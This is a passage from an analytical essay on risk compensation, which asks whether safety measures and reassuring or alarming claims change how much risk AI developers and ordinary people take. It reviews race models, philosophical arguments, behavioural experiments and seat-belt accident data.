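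When one country leads and deploying the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17 percent, both countries deploy it at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the danger can lead the country that is behind to wait. Above 20 percent, the leader can wait too, and if the other country catches up, both use the weaker version. Cutting the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Once the risk is below 17 percent, any further cut lowers that chance, because both countries already deploy the most powerful version at every stage and cannot take more risk in response.

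Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous overall but leaves less room for risk compensation. Bitter rivals already deploy their most powerful technology even when it is very risky, so making it safer helps them sooner. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings with a rival until the findings are good enough to cut the risk substantially. They chose the parameters that produce the percentages, and they always assume that the countries settle on the least dangerous of the available outcomes.

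In some races, developers would not react to claims about danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who lose equally from a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The loss appears on both sides of each developer's choice between waiting and deploying, so it cancels out. Neither a reassuring report nor one that the catastrophe would be ten times worse would change their choices.

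The cancellation breaks down if a developer can lower the risk by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms face a common risk of disaster whenever the more advanced of them gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Suppose the risk is constant above the threshold. Write h for its rate, g for the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, a for the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and b for the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Then:

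- if h is below (1 − g)(a − b), only racing is an equilibrium
- if h is above (1 − g)a, only pacing is, with firms that start level at the threshold staying there
- in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Let a = 2, b = 1 and h = 0.3. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it progresses at nine-tenths of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms pace themselves. Faster safety research makes the firms more cautious here, the reverse of Trammell's result, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up gives up less growth. But if researchers then made the systems above the threshold less dangerous, cutting h from 0.3 to 0.05, the firms would go back to racing and take on some risk where they had taken none. A developer's reaction to safety work therefore depends on whether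 the work reduces the growth lost by waiting or the danger of racing.

Rivals can also learn from published evaluations how capable each other's systems are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close drastically cut safety to win. On balance, public information made the race less dangerous than private information, except when a small lead in performance nearly guaranteed victory.

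### When one party's safety work replaces another's

Trammell kept crowding out separate from risk compensation by assuming that the developer does no safety work of its own. Crowding out appears alone if C and k are instead fixed at 1 and the developer can buy safety work at a cost of 0.1 per unit. The developer will then want S to total about 4. If outsiders supply 1, it buys 3, and if they supply 2, it buys 2. Survival stays at about 78 percent either way, so the outsiders' work only saves the developer money. Their work raises survival only when they supply more than 4.

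This one-for-one replacement assumes that outside work is a perfect substitute for the developer's own. If an outside evaluation found faults that the developer could then fix, it might make the developer's own safety work more productive, and the developer might do more of it. The example also shows that the amount of safety work done by outsiders, such as inspectors, is a poor guide to the total.

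Beliefs about the resources safety requires have a related effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Those who believe safety requires little computing power think they can devote less to reaching a given level of it. Cheaper computing power also does not reliably improve safety. If safety becomes hard enough to maintain as performance rises, developers who can afford more computing power for both end up less safe. In the simplest case, where safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, this happens when a 1 percent rise in performance reduces safety by more than 1 percent.

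One company's precautions may prompt its rivals to add more, instead of crowding theirs out. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to safer, slower development. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Because the commitment must be credible, a press release about safety may achieve little.

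Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months in the model, or 69 months if one rule limits research at all three. If only one lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than under the rule.

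In Gan's scenario, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowered this to about 54 percent, while the common rule lowered it to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the gap between them depends on another group's judgements. But they suggest that safety audits without a limit on speed leave most of the problem in place, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead.

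### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

In all these models, someone chooses to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", argue that safety measures can do harm without any such choice. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not save her. It would be kinder to refuse, since a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. The argument about AI has four premises:

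1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They do not object to safety measures in general, since some, such as sterilising a scalpel, do not help the thing being made safer grow more dangerous.

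A simple example shows the assumptions the argument needs. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, a failure does damage equal to its power at the time, and the first failure ends development. With a 50 percent chance of failure each year, the average damage is 2 units. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 10 percent, the first failure comes later and the average damage rises to 10 units, so under these assumptions it would be better not to adopt them.

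If the dangerous period lasts only ten years, after which people have either solved the problem or stopped, the expected damage is 2 units at a yearly chance of 50 percent, 3 units at 10 percent, and half a unit at 1 percent. A moderate improvement in safety still increases the expected damage, but a large one reduces it because failure is no longer certain. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply Optimism. They doubt that safety can ever be good enough, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment and must be precise where destruction need not be, and because danger will sometimes pull ahead of safety even if the two stay level on average. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but weaker reasons to expect one within any particular decade.

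The other assumption, that the first failure ends development, affects the result even more. If AI keeps growing after each failure, every improvement in safety reduces the expected damage. Over the ten years, that damage is 27.5 units when the yearly chance of failure is 50 percent, 5.5 at 10 percent and about half a unit at 1 percent. The assumption suits a climber, whose fall returns her to the ground, better than it suits AI, because one system's failure does not take the rest of the industry back to an earlier stage.

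Cappelen and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and answer that their reasoning applies afresh to each climb. That answer works only if each failure starts a new climb from the bottom. They also think it somewhat naive to hope that even a severe failure would end all climbing, so it is hard to see why a mild one would. They illustrate the same point with a terrorist who plans to bomb a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack worse, but anyone should still save it. They accept this when the later attacks are certain and saving the village wouldn't affect them, but think the fate of AI is too uncertain for the comparison to settle much.

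They concede more about measures that limit damage. If the climber had handles fixed to the rock, she would climb higher but could also grab them to slow her fall, so climbing with handles "could be a great idea". Many AI precautions limit damage in a similar way. A water utility that can restore its old pump software in minutes suffers less from any bad update, however capable the agent that wrote it. In a comment on *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?*, a LessWrong post about the paper, a reader also objected that the main safety measure proposed by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky is to pause or halt development. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so premise 3 is false in that case.

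The argument still holds against measures that keep a system running well enough for its owners to make it more powerful but don't limit the harm when it fails. This is close to Trammell's warning about safety work that helps the most capable systems most.

### The paradox of doom

Alarm can also weaken precautions. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies this reasoning to human extinction. If each year brings a chance m of one's own death and a chance M of human extinction, a selfish person values next year's consumption at (1 − m)(1 − M) of this year's. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can ignore m, as long as births replace deaths, because their descendants can consume what they leave behind. They must still take M into account, because extinction would leave no descendants.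 People who come to believe that M is higher should therefore become more impatient, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that they will be less willing to invest in preventing extinction.

A benefit 30 years away keeps 74 percent of its value if M is 1 percent, but only 40 percent if M is 3 percent. Because this impatience comes from belief about the risk, an alarming forecast could cause it even if the forecast were wrong.

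But preventing extinction is an unusual investment, because it changes M itself. With a constant population and no other reason to discount, a future worth 1 unit a year has a total value of 1/M, which is 100 units if M is 1 percent and 50 if it is 2 percent. Cutting M by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 11 units in the first case and under 3 in the second, as the paradox predicts. Cutting it to 0.1 percent is worth 900 units in the first case and 950 in the second. A higher estimate of M therefore reduces the value of small precautions but slightly increases the value of a nearly complete solution. Someone who believes that M is zero has no reason to invest in either, so recognizing that there is any risk at all can only strengthen the case for prevention.

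The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk never ends. If the danger from AI lay mostly within one decade, the paradox would largely disappear, because removing one percentage point of risk would save one percent of everything that came afterwards, whether the total risk was 20 percent or 40 percent.

Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe will work, since approving one would also lower people's estimate of M. They offer no evidence that alarm about extinction has made anyone more impatient. They do cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average. With discount rates that high, the effect of one or two percentage points of extinction risk would be hard to detect.

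## Controlled experiments on reassurance and alarm

Experimenters can check whether people react to safety claims as the economists assume in their models. They give some people a reassuring or alarming message, give others a different message or none, and compare what the groups intend to do or actually do afterwards. Because the messages are assigned at random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the message.

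Most of these researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 58 percent of the time when d is 0.3 and about 74 percent of the time when d is 0.9.

### Reassurance during the pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before scientists knew how long recovery protected anyone, some governments considered "immunity passports", certificates that would let people who had recovered travel and return to work. *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity* (Green, Biddlestone and Douglas, 2021) tested how the idea affected people's precautions. The study recruited about 1,730 people through Reddit in June 2020 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups imagined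 that they had recovered from COVID-19 and read about the passports. One of these groups read nothing else. Another also read that, according to early evidence, antibodies meant immunity and recovered people were unlikely to spread the virus. The third also read that the evidence did not establish immunity and that recovered people could still catch and spread the virus. The fourth group was a control, with no scenario to imagine and nothing to read.

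Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how firmly they intended to take various precautions over the next month:

| What people read | Keeping a distance | Wearing a face covering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (control group) | 3.98 | 4.40 |
| The passport idea alone | 3.70 | 4.08 |
| The passport idea, incautiously worded | 3.61 | 4.10 |
| The passport idea, cautiously worded | 4.01 | 4.39 |

The passport idea alone lowered distancing intentions by d = 0.31 compared with the control group, and the incautious version lowered them by d = 0.41. The cautious version had no effect on them. None of the messages made people less willing to wash their hands, which takes little effort.

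The control group is a weak comparison because its members had not imagined recovering. In an earlier study of about 1,600 people, Green and colleagues found that imagining recovery lowered distancing intentions by d = 0.14 without any mention of passports. Comparing the three passport groups with one another avoids this problem. The cautious group's published average was about 0.44 standard deviations above the incautious group's, so wording clearly mattered. But the incautious group was only 0.09 points below the group that read only about passports, which could be chance. People seem to have taken most of the reassurance from the passport idea itself, and a few sentences of caution removed it.

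This experiment tested how a claim affects intended precautions, but it did not measure the belief in between. Green and colleagues describe an experiment by Waller and colleagues that did measure belief. It gave people the same hypothetical positive test result but used different names for the test. People who read "immunity" test thought they were less likely to be reinfected than people who read "antibody" test.

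Real beliefs about having recovered had less consistent effects than imagined recovery. In the earlier study, the 419 people who suspected they had already had COVID-19 intended to keep their distance about as much as everyone else. In the later study, people who felt sure they had recovered intended to distance less, but that result comes from only 106 people, and the same pattern did not appear when it was tested in the earlier study.

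News of a protection that has not yet arrived can also make people less careful. Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipation of COVID-19 vaccines reduces willingness to socially distance*, told some members of a representative Swedish sample how safe, effective and close to release the vaccines were. These people became less willing to keep their distance, stay at home and follow hygiene advice, and they expected life to return to normal sooner. Yet a coming vaccine is a good reason to take more care in the meantime, because someone who avoids infection for a few more months may then have protection for good. With no vaccine in prospect, they may only be delaying the illness. In British focus groups with 51 people, reported in *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* (Williams, Armitage and colleagues, 2021), participants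 also cited the prospect of a vaccine as a reason for breaking the rules, though they reported more rule-breaking by other people than by themselves.

The largest of these pandemic experiments tested whether COVID-19 certificates would lead people to expect to take less care, and found no such effect. Mills, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *An online RCT on behavioural expectations effects of COVID-19 certification policies*, asked 2,726 people in England to imagine that infections were rising and that the government had brought back face coverings and distancing in certain places. Some also read that visitors would need a certificate showing vaccination, or in some versions a negative test instead. These readers expected to take as much care inside as the other participants did. The result was the same for hospitals and care homes as for nightclubs and large events, and did not depend on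 whether readers had kept up with their own vaccinations.

Two differences from the passport experiment may explain this. First, a certificate scheme reassures people about the others in the room, while an immunity passport reassures its holders about themselves. Second, Mills and colleagues' scenario made the precautions compulsory, whereas Green and colleagues asked about general intentions. Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation include freedom to change one's behaviour, which compulsory precautions limit. Timing may also have contributed, since Mills and colleagues ran their trial in August 2022, six months after England had dropped its restrictions, and the scenario may have felt remote by then.

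Studies of people's reported behaviour, rather than their intentions, also have mixed results. In *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, being vaccinated had no overall relation to how much people mixed with others, but people took more risks while vaccination rates in the wider population were rising. *Investigating the causal effects of COVID-19 vaccination*, a study of protective behaviour in Japan, describes earlier findings as inconsistent. These studies did not randomly assign people to receive a reassuring message, so other changes during the vaccination campaign could explain part of the pattern.

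### Near misses

Luck can also reassure people. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not, as when a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied for years how near misses affect the precautions people take later.

The effect of escaping a hazard is hard to separate from the effect of learning about it. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley asked people about flood insurance and about evacuating before a hurricane. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had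 experienced a near miss bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk and natural disasters reacted in the same way as the general public. Near misses may therefore also reassure AI evaluators and the engineers who rely on them, despite their expertise.

People's response to a near miss depends on how they picture it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared three groups of people facing a hurricane. The first was told about an earlier near miss that had done no harm, the second about one with vivid signs of damage, and the third nothing about the past. People in the first group were less likely to protect themselves than people in either of the others. They were also more optimistic in general, which statistically accounted for the effect, while their appetite for risk was no different. Optimism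 was not randomly assigned, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. A resilient near miss looks like a disaster that people avoided, and a vulnerable one looks like a disaster that almost happened. The same event can often be described either way. Suppose an engineer at a water utility stops a harmful update seconds before it would have shut down the pumps. A report that the safeguards worked and no customer lost water presents this as a resilient near miss, while a report that the engineer opened the file only because a meeting had been cancelled presents it as a vulnerable one. If these experiments carry over, managers who read the first report are more likely to cut reviewing hours than managers who read the second, although both reports are accurate.

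Becoming somewhat less cautious after a near miss can be reasonable. If people don't know how often a hazard does damage, each near miss is weak evidence that it rarely does. It is a mistake to treat the near miss as evidence when people have already been told the odds, or when luck plainly decided the result.

A related fear is that people who take precautions against a disaster that never comes will ignore the next warning. Dillon cites a test of this from 1996, when people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. Their study examined real and costly behaviour, but it covered a single false alarm from a type of forecast that people on that coast know well.

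### A helmet that protected nobody

In the best-known recent experiment on risk compensation, the participants did not know that safety was involved. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 adults that the study was about eye movements. The manufacturer of the eye tracker supplied both a bicycle helmet and a baseball cap to hold it in place. The experimenters gave 39 participants the helmet and 41 the cap, then pretended to calibrate the device.

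Participants next played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned fictional money. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and participants then lost the money for that round. Over 30 rounds, helmet wearers averaged 40.4 presses on the balloons that did not burst, against 31.1 for cap wearers (d = 0.59). Helmet wearers also scored 23.2 points, against 18.8, on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences (d = 0.73). Anxiety did not differ between the groups, and how often people cycled or wore helmets made no difference to the results.

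The result, if it is right, is surprising given Hedlund's rule that people compensate only for protection they notice. Nobody had described the helmet as protection, and it could not make a balloon game safer. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety, which made them more willing to take risks in general. They relate this to social priming, in which exposure to an idea influences people's behaviour without their awareness.

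There are several reasons not to rely on Gamble and Walker's helmet study. Researchers have failed to reproduce many of the famous priming results. With 80 people, the estimate is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a very small effect (d of about 0.1) to a very large one (about 1.0). Gamble and Walker measured anxiety before they fitted the headgear, but not sensation seeking. If chance had put more thrill-seekers in the helmet group, that imbalance alone could have produced both results.

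The helmet wearers' extra presses were not necessarily reckless. If every bursting point was equally likely, a player who always stopped at 64 would earn the most on average. Both groups stopped well short of 64, but the helmet wearers came closer. Similarly, a utility manager who cut excessive checking would be taking more risk without necessarily being reckless.

Experiments on actual cycling have produced different results. Fyhri and Phillips, whose work Gamble and Walker discuss, had people ride downhill with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet did not ride faster when they put one on. Gamble and Walker point out that these cyclists, unlike their own participants, knew what the experimenters were varying. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reports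 that a systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues also found little or no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. If anything, helmet wearers rode more carefully. However, careful people may be more likely to choose a helmet, which could hide some compensation in many such comparisons.

Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment is less relevant to safety claims than its fame suggests. A published evaluation affects behavior through what its readers believe, and Gamble and Walker deliberately excluded belief from their experiment.

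### Election forecasts and turnout

Unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, political scientists have tested how people react to a published forecast. They have done this with elections, where a forecast can discourage the voters whose turnout it depends on. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed members of a large American survey panel a hypothetical race. Some saw each candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw each candidate's chance of winning. Seeing the chances of winning made people surer of the result, and many confused a chance of winning with a share of the vote.

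If a forecast gives a candidate 53 percent of the vote, with a typical error of three points, her chance of winning is about 84 percent. The 84 percent makes the race sound safe, even though the same forecast predicts a close vote. The yearly 30 percent and the one in 20,000 for the pumps differ in the same way.

Westwood and colleagues then had people play an election game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. Players voted less when they were shown lopsided chances of winning, but projected vote shares had no detectable effect. The game therefore covers three of the four links, from a published number to a decision that costs money.

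A forecast that lowers turnout is self-negating only if it keeps a larger share of the favourite's supporters at home than of the opponent's. If both sides' turnout falls in equal proportion, the favourite still wins. Westwood and colleagues give some evidence from American elections that forecasts affect the leading side more. They raise the possibility that forecasts contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, but an experiment cannot establish that.

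### Frightening messages

Fear appeals are messages that try to scare people into taking precautions, and health campaigners have used them for decades. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples containing more than 27,000 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by d = 0.29 on average. They worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single act instead of a repeated one. A warning about the pumps might therefore do more to get managers to approve a second team than to keep engineers alert through many updates.

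Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, though individual studies have reported exceptions. Green and colleagues cite one by Cho and Salmon on skin cancer, in which frightening messages had unwanted effects on people who had barely begun to think about protecting themselves. Tannenbaum and colleagues' pooled result is stronger evidence than any single study, but an average over health campaigns might not hold for dangers that individuals can do little about.

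The largest response to a message in the pandemic experiments also came from imagined danger. Green and colleagues asked a group in their earlier study to imagine that they had just tested positive for COVID-19. Distancing intentions rose from 4.21 to 4.81 on the five-point scale (d = 0.93), an effect more than six times that of imagining recovery. This does not show that alarm is six times as powerful as reassurance, because people who imagine being infected have others to protect and official advice to follow, and the control group already had strong habits of caution that reassurance had to overcome.

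Experiments on messages about AI have mostly measured concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, about harms it already causes, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern throughout.

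This counters the common complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention from the problems AI causes today, at least as far as the public's stated worries go. It also shows that alarm about AI can reach people and change what they think, the first two links. But people can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, while money and staff time are more limited. A company that paid for more tests of catastrophic risk might still pay for fewer tests of bias, and a survey of people's worries would not show this.

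### Racing under a stated risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave online participants a financial incentive to ignore a known danger. Participants played in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. Each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

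Unsafe choices built up a risk of "setback", which wiped out a player's earnings from the race but could strike only those who won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe every time reached the maximum risk, one who did so half the time reached half of it, and so on. Everyone knew the maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For the 338 players in the main analysis, the results from the second round onward were as follows (the last column multiplies the other two):

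| Maximum risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Average risk built up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no sign of this (d = −0.03). Players who had accepted riskier gambles in an earlier task also did not choose Unsafe more often in the race.

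The table also allows a rough test of risk compensation, if one reads it from the bottom up. Suppose someone makes the technology safer, so that the maximum falls from 90 to 60 percent. Players who wanted to keep their risk constant, as Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts, would have raised their Unsafe choices from 56 to about 85 percent. They left them where they were and kept the whole safety gain. At a maximum of 10 percent, players did choose Unsafe somewhat more, but that gave back only about 2 percent of the reduction in risk. (Even players who always chose Unsafe could have given back only about a tenth of it.)

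This test has an important flaw, because the groups played on different dates and participants were not randomly assigned to them. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the other results. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality and other characteristics.

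The rules rewarded a good deal of unsafe play, so the 56 percent should also not be read as indifference to danger. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins by half a step, her risk is only 10 percent, and she can expect about 99 units. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe earns 5.4 units, while one who chooses Safe once and Unsafe eight times earns 16.6 and runs no risk, since she loses the race. Stating a higher maximum changes little of this for a player who plans to choose Unsafe only occasionally, so the lack of a reaction is less surprising than it looks.

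Players did seem to react to each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had done so in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and the evidence for it is weaker than that figure suggests. Two players in a pair may behave alike simply because their race went badly from the start. When the analysis allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the comparable estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

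The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but only in some versions of the analysis. In the simplest version that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment reasonably supports the idea that people match a rival's risks, as developers do in many of the racing models, but gives little support to the idea that trailing makes them reckless.

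### From volunteers to institutions

Biggs argues that experiments set a lower bound on the effect belief can have. This holds when researchers measure behaviour, but measures of intentions can overstate or understate the effect. Someone who ticks a box saying that he will stop keeping his distance takes no risk by doing so, and he may change his mind when he is near a stranger who seems ill. He may also claim to be more careful than he is because he knows that researchers are watching.

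The stakes were small even in the experiments where people made real choices. Gamble and Walker's players won imaginary money, and participants in the AI race could earn at most £5 in bonuses. An AI developer that relaxes its safety testing may gain billions of dollars, but it may also lose the company. Raising both the reward and the penalty could make people more or less cautious, so these results can't simply be scaled up.

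Nearly all these experiments also ended within an hour of the message. A utility's managers might ignore a reassuring report for months, then cut reviewing hours when they set the next budget, by which time they have also had a year without incidents. Alarm might fade over the same period. Researchers would need to measure repeatedly to learn how long either effect lasts, and HIV prevention trials, which follow people's behaviour for months, are a better model than a single questionnaire.

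Organisations also divide among several people what a volunteer in an experiment does alone. An evaluator writes the claim, a manager reads it, an engineer does the checking, and a customer suffers if the checking fails. Unless a rule fixes the hours spent on review, reassuring one manager may change how carefully a hundred engineers work. Experiments in which people approve or refuse an AI agent's commands are closer to the engineer's job, but not to the manager's.

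Small average effects can matter a great deal when decisions have a threshold. Suppose managers differ in how safe they think the agent is, and only those at least one standard deviation above the average, about 16 percent, dismiss the second team. A reassuring report that shifts everyone by 0.3 standard deviations, about the effect of the passport idea, raises that to 24 percent. The number of utilities that lose their second team rises by half, although most managers make the same decision as before.

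Managers also rarely decide alone, and the experiments show little about how groups react. Dillon raises the case of a group in which some members have had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. Nobody has established whose experience would prevail once they discussed it.

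## Accident and health records after protection improved

Accident and health records cover far more people than any experiment, and over years instead of minutes. Those people were also risking their lives, not a few pounds. But nobody assigned their protection at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Peltzman's claim

In the late 1960s the US government made car manufacturers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman looked for that reduction in the national figures and could not find it. He was most confident that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the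 Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). His estimates suggested that fewer car occupants had died but more pedestrians had, and that there were more nonfatal accidents. Drivers who felt safer and drove faster would produce this pattern.

Researchers still use both of Peltzman's comparisons. In the first, they compare the reduction in harm that engineers expect from a safety device with the reduction in the records, and attribute any shortfall to risk compensation. In the second, they look at harm to people the device cannot protect. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise when drivers start wearing seat belts, the drivers may have become less careful.

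Both comparisons can mislead. The benefits of protection can fall short of engineers' predictions because the predictions were too optimistic, and pedestrian deaths also depend on how much people walk and where. Traynor, in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993), warned that factors other than drivers' behaviour could produce either result. People who choose protection, such as bicycle helmets, also differ from those who don't. Careful people may choose it more often, which would make risk compensation harder to see, but so may people who face more danger, which would look like risk compensation.

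Another gap in police crash reports is that they include only drivers who crashed, as Maheshri and Winston (2026) describe in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Researchers can use the reports to compare belted and unbelted people in a collision, but not to learn whether wearing a belt makes a collision more likely, which is the effect compensation would have.

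Peltzman's own result did not hold up under later analysis. Critics objected that his totals mixed cars with motorcycles. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no offset. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still believes that people respond to safety rules by taking some additional risk, and says the debate is about how much.

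### Seat-belt laws

The United States offered a better test because its states passed seat-belt laws at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, combined the dates of these laws with death records and with surveys in which observers at road junctions counted belt wearers. They found no sign that states had timed their laws in response to a trend in deaths.

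The results depend heavily on the comparison used. The table shows the change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by a tenth, for example from 50 to 55 percent.

| Comparison | Car occupants | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Across states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use that the laws predict | −1.3% | −0.4% |

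In the first row, higher seat belt use goes with more deaths, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav argue that this bias is probably why some earlier researchers found compensation. Using seat belt laws to estimate the effect largely removes the bias, because the laws changed belt use for a reason unrelated to how dangerous the roads were. By this estimate, belts saved occupants' lives, and the effect on pedestrians and cyclists is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

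A result that is not distinguishable from chance still allows for some compensation, but not much. At the top of the 95 percent range, the same rise in belt use would increase pedestrian and cyclist deaths by about 2 percent. About 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists died each year, compared with 35,000 car occupants, so there would be roughly 100 more deaths outside cars and 470 fewer inside them. The added deaths would cancel about a fifth of the saving.

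Drivers might also have offset some of the belts' benefit to people in their own cars by driving less carefully. Crash studies suggest that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by about 45 percent. If that held for everyone, raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would cut deaths by about 14 percent, which is close to the federal government's estimate, but Cohen and Einav's figures imply a reduction of 4 to 8 percent.

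Maheshri and Winston compare two estimates that measure different things. The estimate of 40 to 60 percent, from crash-based research, is the fall in risk for one person who buckles up. The estimate of about 10 percent, from the other kind of study, is the response of a whole state's death rate to a proportionate rise in belt use. They see the gap as a sign of how far crash-based research overlooks changes in behaviour, but when measured the same way, the estimates are 14 percent and 4 to 8 percent.

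If reckless driving explained that gap, drivers would have to get into deadly crashes about 7 to 12 percent more often, and pedestrian deaths should have risen by roughly the same proportion. Cohen and Einav's estimates imply that pedestrian deaths fell by about 1 percent, with a range that extends to a rise of about 6 percent. Compensation is therefore unlikely to account for the whole shortfall. Cohen and Einav attribute it to the government estimating belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of from people observed on the road.

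One of Cohen and Einav's results points the other way. In one version of their analysis, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose by about 9 percent in states whose first seat belt law let police stop drivers just for being unbelted. They could not explain the increase, though it disappeared when they analysed death rates instead of the logarithms of those rates.

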